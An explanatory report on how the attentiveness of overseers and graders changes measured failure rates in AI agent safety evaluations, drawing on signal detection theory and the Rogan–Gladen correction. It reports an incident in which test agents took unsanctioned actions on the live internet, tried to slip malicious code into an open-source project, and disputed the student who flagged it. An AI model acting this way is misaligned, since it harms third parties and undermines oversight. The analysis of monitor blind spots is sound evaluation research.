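# How an overseer's vigilance changes the safety results of AI agent evaluations

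## What it means for a safety result to depend on the overseer

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an airline's booking system, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies and government testers evaluate agents partly to learn how often they do something harmful. Many of these tests include an overseer who can stop or correct the agent's actions during a run. The overseer may be a person who approves commands, a second language model that plays a customer, or an automated check. The harm testers record therefore depends on both how often the agent goes wrong and how many of its errors the overseer catches.

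Both parts were publicly visible in an incident in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models, had given agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the exercise comprised 122 runs with seven models and two networks. AISI left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' misuse filters for realism. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, refused it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

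Reuters (2026) later identified the person who had raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He was looking for projects to contribute to when he found the code and posted a warning. The agent posted replies disputing it, which "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone," he told Reuters. He asked a chatbot to check his reading of the code and stood by his warning, and the maintainer later agreed with him.

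If Demir had spent that week on something else, or had given in, the agent would still have made the same attempt, and malicious code could have ended up in software that other people install. The maintainer might have spotted the problem without Demir's help, but we can't know. AISI reached much the same conclusion, writing that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

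### Where someone can step in

Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial, or run. The transcript is the complete record of the run. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may say in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation is in the database. The harness is the software that feeds the model information and executes its tool calls, so testing an agent always means testing a model and a harness together.

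*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) widens the unit under test further, to S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that hands over authority and may remain available to clarify, approve or take over. Replacing one approving user with another therefore changes S, even if the model, the software and the database stay the same.

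An overseer can be involved at several points in a run. A coding agent may wait for approval before it executes a command, as with the permission prompts in Anthropic's Claude Code. A customer-service agent may ask a confirmation question, such as whether to cancel a booking and charge the fee, and act on the answer. This kind of direct intervention is commonly called human-in-the-loop. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) contrasts it with human-on-the-loop, where a person monitors the system and steps in when needed. An approval gate holds the action until someone answers, so the typical failure is that the overseer approves a request without reading it. Under monitoring, the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so an overseer who looks away can miss an action they would have stopped.

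*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds batch review and AI-assisted oversight to the list because people cannot approve every action once agents execute long chains of them. Reviewing finished work prevents harm only if the work has not yet taken effect. The open-source maintainer could prevent harm this way because a proposed change stays out of the project until a maintainer accepts it. When an agent does something irreversible before asking, Zhu and Cai call the exchange "notification rather than control".

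What the overseer can see also depends on their position. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that approval requests make users judge whether each step is safe while they are also trying to get a job done. They warn that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable, so its reliability has to be measured.

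### Four rates on 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and attempts something harmful or wrong in 50 of them. Its error rate, which counts attempts before anyone intervenes, is 5%. An overseer sees every action and stops 40 of the 50 errors, so the detection rate (the share of errors the overseer catches) is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. The overseer also objects to 19 of the 950 acceptable actions, a false-alarm rate of 2%. The 10 errors the overseer misses take effect, so the escaped-error rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

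If a less attentive overseer reviews the same 1,000 actions and stops only 20 of the 50 errors, the error rate is still 5%, but the detection rate halves to 40% and the escaped-error rate triples to 3%. A reader who saw only the escaped errors would think the agent was three times as dangerous as before.

The denominators are easy to mix up. Detection is a share of the errors, the false-alarm rate is a share of the acceptable actions, and the error rate and escaped-error rate are shares of all actions. A false-alarm rate of only 2% produces 19 needless objections, nearly half as many as the 40 errors caught, because it applies to 950 acceptable actions. A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, because an overseer who objects to every action detects 100% of errors but lets no work get done.

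It also matters whether one counts actions or runs. AISI's 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Other models took none in 44 runs. Even these per-run figures are only rough error rates. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

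All four rates can be calculated only if someone knows which actions are errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found only moderate agreement between reviewers about which actions were risky in a sample of 125 agent actions weighted towards hard cases (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Some apparent misses may therefore be differences of opinion. One way round this is to plant errors, because whoever built the case knows the right answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad cases into the stream of approvals and counting how many the overseers catch. For cases from past activity, it recommends first settling the right answer, with ample time, and then comparing it with what overseers catch under their normal workload.

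### The overseer and the grader

Evaluations also have a grader, which looks for errors after the run and decides whether the agent failed. The grader may be a program that checks the database, a language model that applies a written rubric, or a person. An error takes effect if the overseer misses it, but one that the grader misses only makes the failure count wrong, because the run is already over.

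The same software can serve as either. A program that scans commands for dangerous deletions is an overseer if it runs before each command and can block it, and a grader if it scans the log the next morning. In the AISI incident, the maintainer was an overseer, though the evaluation's design did not include one, and the staff who read the runs afterwards were graders. Demir does not fit either role exactly, because he could not block the change but flagged a problem that someone with that power could act on.

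Graders also differ in what they look at. In the example of 1,000 actions, a grader who reads the transcripts can count all 50 errors, while one who inspects only the outcome can find at most the 10 that escaped, because the 40 that the overseer stopped did not change the final state. Zhu and Cai ask evaluators to report attempted, technically completed, policy-compliant and externally verified outcomes separately, which would distinguish the 50 errors the agent made from the 10 that escaped.

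The distinction between overseer and grader seems less clear when one language model plays the customer and then rates the agent. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, a model plays the customer and a program then checks the database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied such models both as customers and as raters of the service, and compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks.

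A simulated customer can act first as an overseer and then as a grader, depending on whether its reply can still change what the agent does. If the agent proposes the wrong flight and the customer objects, the agent can still book the right one, so the objection is oversight. Once the conversation is over, a rating of two stars instead of four doesn't change the booking, so the rating is grading. A rating that the agent could read and act on during the run would count as oversight.

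The two jobs are still distinct when one model does both, but the reported failure rate can become less accurate. A model that failed to recognise the wrong flight during the conversation is less likely to catch it when grading. If the overseer and a separate grader each miss 20% of the 50 errors, independently, 10 errors escape the overseer and about 2 of those go uncounted. In the extreme case, where a single model does both jobs and misses the same errors both times, all 10 go uncounted and the reported failure rate is zero. Under the same assumption, using the less attentive overseer from the earlier example in both roles would let 30 errors escape, and the reported rate would still be zero.

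Zhou and colleagues found weaknesses in both roles. Simulated customers tended to change course quietly where people pushed back on the agent's errors, and the models gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall score by 18% of the rating scale. But a model that did well in one role did not necessarily do well in the other. In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 reacted to errors most like people, scoring 88 out of 100, but scored only 72 for agreement with their ratings. Claude 3 Haiku had the best agreement on ratings, at 78, and one of the lowest scores for reactions, at 57. These differences are a good reason to test each role separately, but the scores measure resemblance to people rather than error detection, so they don't show how often one model would miss the same error in both roles.

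### Three questions behind one score

A published failure rate might measure how the agent behaves alone, how the agent and the overseer perform together, or how much of the harm the evaluators find. For AISI's agents, these measures differ widely. The agents on their own took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but the agents and the people they encountered together caused no real-world harm that AISI could find.

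The figure of "10 of 122" came from a thorough search that began because one data transfer looked odd. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but none were known until the 28th, when an alert came from general security monitoring that was not built to watch the evaluation. AISI then checked the full set of runs with automated scans and expert readers. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

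Some evaluators measure the agent and overseer together. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to assess agents for use in companies, reports the reliability, oversight burden and cost of a specific pairing of people and AI "rather than certifying the agent in isolation". Testing the pair directly makes sense because a strong agent and a capable reviewer do not necessarily make a strong team. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The drawback is that the result applies only to the pairing tested, so a company with busier or less expert reviewers cannot take it as a measure of its own risk.

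These invented set-ups show how much a single score can hide. Each has 1,000 actions, and the grader counts only errors that took effect.

| Set-up | Errors attempted | Stopped by overseer | Escaped | Recorded by grader | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, no overseer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Error-prone agent, attentive overseer | 50 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Error-prone agent, inattentive overseer, weak grader | 50 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 0.8% |

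The three would tie on a leaderboard. Three times as many errors take effect with the inattentive overseer as with the attentive one, but the weak grader misses enough of them to make the scores equal. If a customer then runs the agents with nobody watching, 10 errors from the careful agent still take effect, compared with 50 from the error-prone agent.

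## How missed errors change the measured failure rate

The escaped-error rate follows from the agent's error rate, p, and the overseer's detection rate, d. A share 1 − d of the errors gets through, so the escaped-error rate is

p(1 − d)

With p = 5% and d = 80%, this gives 5% × 20% = 1%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 actions.

The formula is exact if d is the share of the agent's actual errors that the overseer stops, which can differ from the average detection rate across tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and the overseer catches 90% of those errors. The other half are hard, with an error rate of 9%, and the overseer catches 50%. The average error rate is 5% and the average detection rate is 70%, so multiplying 5% by the 30% missed predicts that 1.5% of actions end in an escaped error. The true figure is 2.3%, because most of the errors occur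 in the hard tasks, where the overseer catches a smaller share of them. A tester who plants errors evenly across easy and hard tasks could make this mistake.

Noticing an error is also not enough to stop it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but the response never removed the error. The absence of fixes is partly due to the sample, which included only failed runs, since a run that recovered would usually have succeeded. Still, using 31% as a value for d would mean counting warnings that did not lead to a fix.

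### From one action to a whole run

An agent takes many actions in a run, and a single escaped error may be enough to do damage. The chance that any one action passes without an escaped error is 1 − p(1 − d). If the actions are independent, the chance that all n of them do is that number raised to the power n, so the chance of at least one escaped error is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

If an agent errs in 0.2% of its risky actions and takes 50 such actions in a run, the chance of at least one escaped error with no overseer is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%.

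How much an overseer lowers this risk depends on d, which can be very small. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was asked to approve one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts of a coding session. Only 13.6% refused. At d = 0.136, the risk for the run falls from 9.5% to 8.3%. At d = 0.9, it falls to 1.0%. Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would lower the risk by nearly as much.

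The formula assumes that p and d stay the same from action to action, and that one error or miss doesn't change the chance of another. Researchers have debated a similar assumption about how agents fail on long tasks. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, so that doubling the length squares the probability of success. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish whether it does. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a failure rate that declines within each task, because agents fail the hard tasks early and mostly easy ones remain.

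Repeated attempts at the same task show that failures cluster. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. The error rate can also depend on the length of the run. In Zhao's own experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. A value of p from short tests may therefore be too low for long runs.

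An overseer's misses can cluster as well. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and users who see no prompts can't use them to refuse actions. Suppose an overseer catches no errors in a quarter of runs and every error in the rest, for an average detection rate of 75%. The agent takes 50 actions per run and errs in 5% of its actions in both kinds of run.

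An average of 0.625 errors escape per run, whether the overseer catches a steady 75% of errors or misses them in clusters. With steady detection, 47% of runs contain at least one escaped error, compared with 23% when misses are clustered, but those 23% average 2.7 escaped errors each. The independence formula therefore overstates how many runs have escaped errors and understates how many errors escape in those runs. For a user whose prompts are always off, the chance of at least one escaped error in a run is 92%. When only 0.2% of actions are errors, clustering hardly changes the share of runs with an escaped error (2.4% instead of 2.5%), because few runs contain more than one error.

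### When the ranking of agents changes

If an overseer catches the same share, d, of every agent's errors, all the error rates are multiplied by 1 − d and the ranking stays the same. At any detection rate below 100%, an agent with a 5% error rate will have two and a half times as many escaped errors as one with a 2% error rate.

The detection rate still decides whether each agent meets an absolute limit. If the highest acceptable escaped-error rate is t, then setting p(1 − d) equal to t and solving for d gives the break-even value, the lowest detection rate at which the agent passes:

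d = 1 − t/p

With a limit of 1% on uncaught errors, the agent that errs 2% of the time needs an overseer who catches at least 50% of its errors, and the agent that errs 5% of the time needs one who catches at least 80%. Both agents pass if the overseer catches 90% of errors, only the better agent passes at 60%, and neither passes at 40%.

Good oversight also makes the ranking harder to see in a test of limited size. Over 1,000 tasks with no overseer, these two agents would cause about 20 and 50 errors, and chance would almost never reverse a gap that large. An overseer who catches 90% of errors would miss about 2 and 5. If errors occur independently, the worse agent would have as few missed errors as the better one, or fewer, in roughly one test in six.

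The measured ranking of two agents can be the reverse of their true ranking when an overseer finds one agent's errors easier to catch than the other's. For example, agent A might make obvious errors in 4% of tasks, such as trying to delete a customer's whole account when asked to change an address, while agent B makes plausible errors in only 1% of tasks, such as issuing a refund that is slightly too large.

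| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Detection rate, attentive overseer | 90% | 20% |
| Escaped-error rate | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Detection rate, halved | 45% | 10% |
| Escaped-error rate | 2.2% | 0.9% |

A appears twice as safe as B with the attentive overseer, but more than twice as dangerous when both detection rates halve, although neither agent has changed. A's result depends heavily on the overseer, who was stopping 3.6 of its errors in every 100 tasks, compared with only 0.2 of B's. The agents tie once both detection rates fall by about 12%, to 79% for A and 18% for B, and A appears more dangerous if both rates fall further.

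A detection rate therefore depends on both the overseer and the kind of error. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with data from students who searched two railway signalling programs for 16 planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. The two methods did about equally well on average, with readers missing 43% of the faults and testers 48%, but they differed widely on individual faults. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, while another was missed by 78% of the readers and 19% of the testers.

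The difference depended partly on the type of fault, so the two averages alone can't predict how many faults reading or testing would leave in a particular program. Readers missed 70% of the faults in code that used a particular kind of route label, while testers missed 29%. For all other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. Reading would leave more than twice as many faults as testing in a program that had only route-label faults, but fewer in a program that had none of them.

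### Errors the grader misses

So far, this report has counted every escaped error as a failure. In practice, a grader can miss real failures or mark sound runs as failures. Doctors face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease, and gives a way to adjust it.

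Let f be the true failure rate, s the grader's detection rate and c its specificity, which is the share of sound runs that it passes, or one minus its false-alarm rate. (Medical writers call s "sensitivity", but it is not the same as d′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory.) The grader records a share s of the real failures and a share 1 − c of the sound runs, so the apparent failure rate, a, is

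a = fs + (1 − f)(1 − c)

Suppose 10% of runs truly fail, and the grader detects 60% of failures and has a specificity of 98%. It correctly records failures in 10% × 60% = 6% of runs, and wrongly records them in 90% × 2% = 1.8%. The apparent failure rate is 7.8%. Solving the equation for f gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

f = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here that is (0.078 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 0.10, which recovers the true 10%.

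The apparent rate is too low in this example, but it can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models, and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. For the grader above, missed failures and false alarms cancel when about 4.8% of runs fail. If only 1% fail, the apparent rate is 2.6%, and about three-quarters of the recorded failures are false. Agents with good overseers will often have true failure rates low enough for this to happen, because the overseers catch most of their errors.

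The correction requires evaluators to know s and c. Lee and colleagues estimate them by having people label a sample of the cases that the language model has graded. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled cases are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That may be narrow enough for a benchmark where models score between 30% and 90%, but it is far too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%.

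A small sample can produce a negative corrected rate, which is impossible for a real failure rate. This happens whenever the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of the four corrected rates fell below zero for a film catalogue in which people had found only three cases of one of the two types. The correction also becomes less stable as s + c − 1 approaches zero, its value for a grader who guesses, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimates.

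Correcting the failure rate doesn't help when the grader reports no failures, because with an apparent rate of zero the formula gives zero or a negative number for any value of s. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated quality gate of a food-ordering agent with careful human review of the same test conversations. The gate recorded no failures in 100 conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

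In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule, so none of the notes led to a recorded failure. The reported score therefore depends on the detection rate of the whole grading system, which can be far lower than that of the model inside it.

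The values of s and c may also differ between agents, just as the overseer's detection rate does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but when Mistral Large was the grader, Gemma 3's raw score was 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both scores using the same values of s and c, this false deficit grew to 33 points.

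The shared values failed because the grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 (s + c − 1 was 0.09) than for Qwen 2.5 (0.38). A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, restored the right order but overstated Gemma 3's lead, at about 15 points. To rank agents by corrected scores, evaluators would therefore need to check the grader against human labels for each agent.

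### When overseer and grader miss the same errors

The reported failure rate depends on how much the errors missed by the overseer and the grader overlap. It can drop to zero when both miss the same errors, as in the earlier example of 50 errors. Suppose that an agent makes errors in 10% of tasks and that the overseer and the grader each miss 40% of errors, ignoring false alarms. Errors then get past the overseer in 4% of tasks. The grader counts failures in 2.4% of tasks if its misses are independent of the overseer's, and in none if it misses the same errors.

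Most real pairs will fall somewhere between these cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two checkers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share of errors that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the chance that both checkers would miss an error if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra chance from correlation. With both miss rates at 40%, the total is 0.16 + 0.24ρ. Multiplying this by the 10% error rate gives the share of all tasks that have an error nobody records.

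| How the misses overlap | Errors that escape | Counted by grader | Never counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader catches all that the overseer misses | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Moderately correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 4.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Identical blind spots (ρ = 1) | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0% |

This overlap can also make the Rogan–Gladen correction inaccurate. Suppose evaluators test the grader on a representative sample of all the agent's errors and correctly find that it detects 60%. If ρ = 0.3, they would divide the reported failure rate of 1.7% by 0.6 and conclude that 2.8% of tasks fail, when 4% actually do. Their estimate is too low because the grader can count only errors the overseer missed, and it detects just 42% of those. To correct the rate accurately, they would have to measure the grader's detection rate on escaped errors.

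Two checkers who don't influence each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. A fault that one code reader has missed is probably difficult, so the next reader is more likely to miss it too. For one of the railway programs, the data of Littlewood and colleagues imply that two code readers working separately would both miss 24% of the faults, compared with 17% if their misses were independent. The difference equals the variance in difficulty across faults.

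Two different methods can miss fewer of the same faults than they would if their misses were independent, provided that faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. In the other railway program, a reader and a tester would both miss the same 18% of the faults, compared with the 22% predicted by independence. An evaluation might get a similar benefit from an overseer who reads each command and a grader that checks the final database, because they work from different evidence.

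Using two language models from different developers is a weaker way to get this kind of variety. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on claims whose truth was known. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. When the test used the models' internal activity instead of their answers, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%).

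If those correlations held in the example above, switching to a grader from another family would raise the reported failure rate from 1.5% to 1.8%, still well below the true 4%. Keeping the original family but raising the grader's detection rate from 60% to 80% would raise the reported rate to 2.5%. The comparison is only illustrative, because judging fixed claims differs from catching an agent's errors, but it suggests that improving a grader's accuracy may help more than switching to another family.

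However, choosing more accurate models may make their errors less varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one decision model, a different kind of automated judge.

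Even a person and a program can miss many of the same errors. In Anthropic's study, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers approved 110 of those 116. The testers would have approved about 100 if their misses had been independent of the check's. The difference of about 10 commands matters when people are expected to catch what the automated check lets through, because the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall but only 5% of the ones the check had missed.

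## Telling errors apart and being ready to object

An overseer can catch more errors by getting better at telling them from acceptable actions, or by objecting more often. The detection rate alone can't show which happened. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, the attentive overseer stopped 40 of the 50 errors and the less attentive one stopped 20. The less attentive overseer may have understood the commands less well, or understood them equally well but wanted stronger evidence before interrupting.

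Signal detection theory separately measures how well an overseer can tell errors from correct actions and how ready they are to object. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it in the 1940s and 1950s, and psychologists, including David Green and John Swets, adapted it to human perception. Doctors now also use it to assess diagnostic tests, and engineers use it to assess automated classifiers.

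### Two curves and a criterion

The theory assumes that each action gives the overseer some amount of evidence of trouble, anywhere from none to overwhelming. Errors produce more evidence on average than acceptable actions do, but both vary, so a command that deletes a folder the user wanted to keep can look less alarming than one that deletes a folder the user wanted gone. Plotting how often each amount occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for acceptable actions and one for errors, with the error curve further to the right.

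The overseer has to turn this evidence into a yes or a no, and does so by setting a criterion, the amount of evidence needed before objecting. Because the curves overlap, any criterion produces some mistakes. With the attentive overseer's numbers, the four possible outcomes are:

| | Overseer objects | Overseer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Error (50) | Hit: 40 | Miss: 10 |
| Acceptable action (950) | False alarm: 19 | Correct acceptance: 931 |

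Two rates are enough to locate the criterion and both curves, if the curves are normal distributions of equal width. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A false-alarm rate of 2% puts the criterion 2.05 standard deviations above the average acceptable action. A detection rate of 80% puts it 0.84 below the average error. The two averages are therefore 2.05 + 0.84 = 2.9 standard deviations apart. This distance is the overseer's sensitivity, d′:

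d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The position of the criterion, c, is its distance from the point midway between the two averages:

c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The overseer needs strong evidence to object when c is positive, but only weak evidence when c is negative. For the attentive overseer, c is 0.6. (This c is not the specificity in the Rogan–Gladen correction.)

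The less attentive overseer's detection rate of 40% could have two different explanations. If d′ is still 2.9, the criterion must have risen to 1.7 and the false-alarm rate fallen to 0.08%, which is less than one needless objection in 950 acceptable actions. If the false-alarm rate is still 2%, d′ has fallen to 1.8. An organisation could address the higher criterion by making it easier or more rewarding to object. Those changes would do little for an overseer with a low d′, who would need better information, more training or more time.

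### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

An overseer with a d′ of 2.9 can have almost any detection rate, depending on the criterion. Different criteria give 43% detection with 0.1% false alarms, 80% with 2%, 95% with 10% or 99% with 30%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs. Changing the criterion moves the overseer along the curve, and a higher d′ moves the whole curve towards perfect detection with no false alarms.

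An overseer who objects to everything will catch every error, even with a d′ of zero, which means they cannot tell errors from correct work. Every ROC curve ends at this point. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI work, warns that scoring only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". It recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the false ones and counting how many of the true ones people change.

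*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language models that check other models' work. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations broke exactly one requirement, and the models were always shown a customer review that revealed the fault. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same but varied the assistant's account of how carefully it had checked its answer.

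Together, the models caught 99.3% of the errors with no such account and 100% with the most elaborate one. But in the model most affected, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts became more detailed. On a test with only planted errors, this overseer would have looked almost perfect, although it rejected nearly every correct answer. The two Claude models in the study barely changed. The near-perfect detection may also not carry over to hidden errors, because the evidence was always in view.

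The criterion can also shift in people without a visible change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their criterion, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

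Both numbers are hard to estimate from small tests. If an overseer catches every planted error, z(100%) is infinite and so is d′. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors. Catching 5 out of 5 then counts as 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, and catching 50 out of 50 counts as 99%. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, d′ is 3.4 in the small test and 4.4 in the large one, though both overseers caught every error. A test with five planted errors therefore can't distinguish a good overseer from an excellent one.

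### When a good overseer should object less

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of actions that are errors, M the cost of missing an error instead of catching it, and F the cost of objecting to an acceptable action instead of letting it through. Given evidence x, objecting is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent is higher:

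P(error | x) × M > P(acceptable | x) × F

Bayes' rule says that the odds of an error, given the evidence, are the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio, L(x), is how many times more often errors produce that evidence than acceptable actions do. The overseer should therefore object when

L(x) > [(1 − p)/p] × (F/M)

For two normal curves of equal width, L(x) equals e^(d′x), with x measured from the midpoint. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion, in a form equivalent to the one that Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive:

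c = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(F/M)] / d′

The criterion rises as errors become rarer, because (1 − p)/p grows, and falls as misses become more serious, because F/M shrinks. The table gives the formula's results for an overseer with a d′ of 2.9.

| Error rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | −0.32 | 96% | 12.8% | 0.77% |
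| 5% | 10 | 0.22 | 89% | 4.7% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.79 | 75% | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.59 | 45% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.00 | 93% | 7.4% | 0.007% |

This overseer, though neither lazy nor tired, misses more than half the errors of an agent that fails once in 1,000 actions. When a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, catching more errors isn't worth the extra needless objections. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best detection rate goes back up to 93%.

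The escaped-error rate therefore falls more slowly than the agent's error rate. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% makes errors 50 times less often than one with a rate of 5%, but if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms in both cases, its escaped-error rate is only about ten times lower. Testers who plant errors in a fifth of all actions might measure a detection rate of 96% and wrongly assume it holds for an agent that rarely fails.

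Low sensitivity makes these effects stronger, because the formula divides by d′. If 1% of actions are errors and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an overseer with a d′ of 2.9 should catch 75% of errors. An overseer with a d′ of 1 should catch only 4%, because nearly all of the extra objections needed to catch more would be wrong. Approving almost everything can therefore be sensible for an overseer who can't understand what the agent is doing.

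The same logic applies when a person has their own answer and must decide whether to take an AI's advice instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this choice and finds that a neutral criterion is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that the person does better by accepting more of the AI's advice when the AI is more accurate.

Real overseers don't follow the formula exactly. According to *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015), people don't easily adjust their criterion to a task's actual costs and benefits. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people with an automated warning system moved their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough. The table shows the best policy for an overseer who knows the error rate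 and the costs, and we need experiments to measure how far people depart from it.

### The two-stage check in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave detailed figures for an overseer made entirely of software. In this mode, a language model decides whether to block the agent's riskier actions, replacing a person who answers permission prompts. The first stage of the check gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, a second stage looks at the same information and reasons before deciding.

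The first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.85 |

The second stage raised the criterion by about 0.9, so the full check needs much more evidence to block an action, but it also raised d′. If Anthropic had only made the first stage less cautious, moving it along its own ROC curve until false alarms fell to 0.4%, the theory predicts a detection rate of 59% instead of 83%. The extra reasoning seems to account for the difference.

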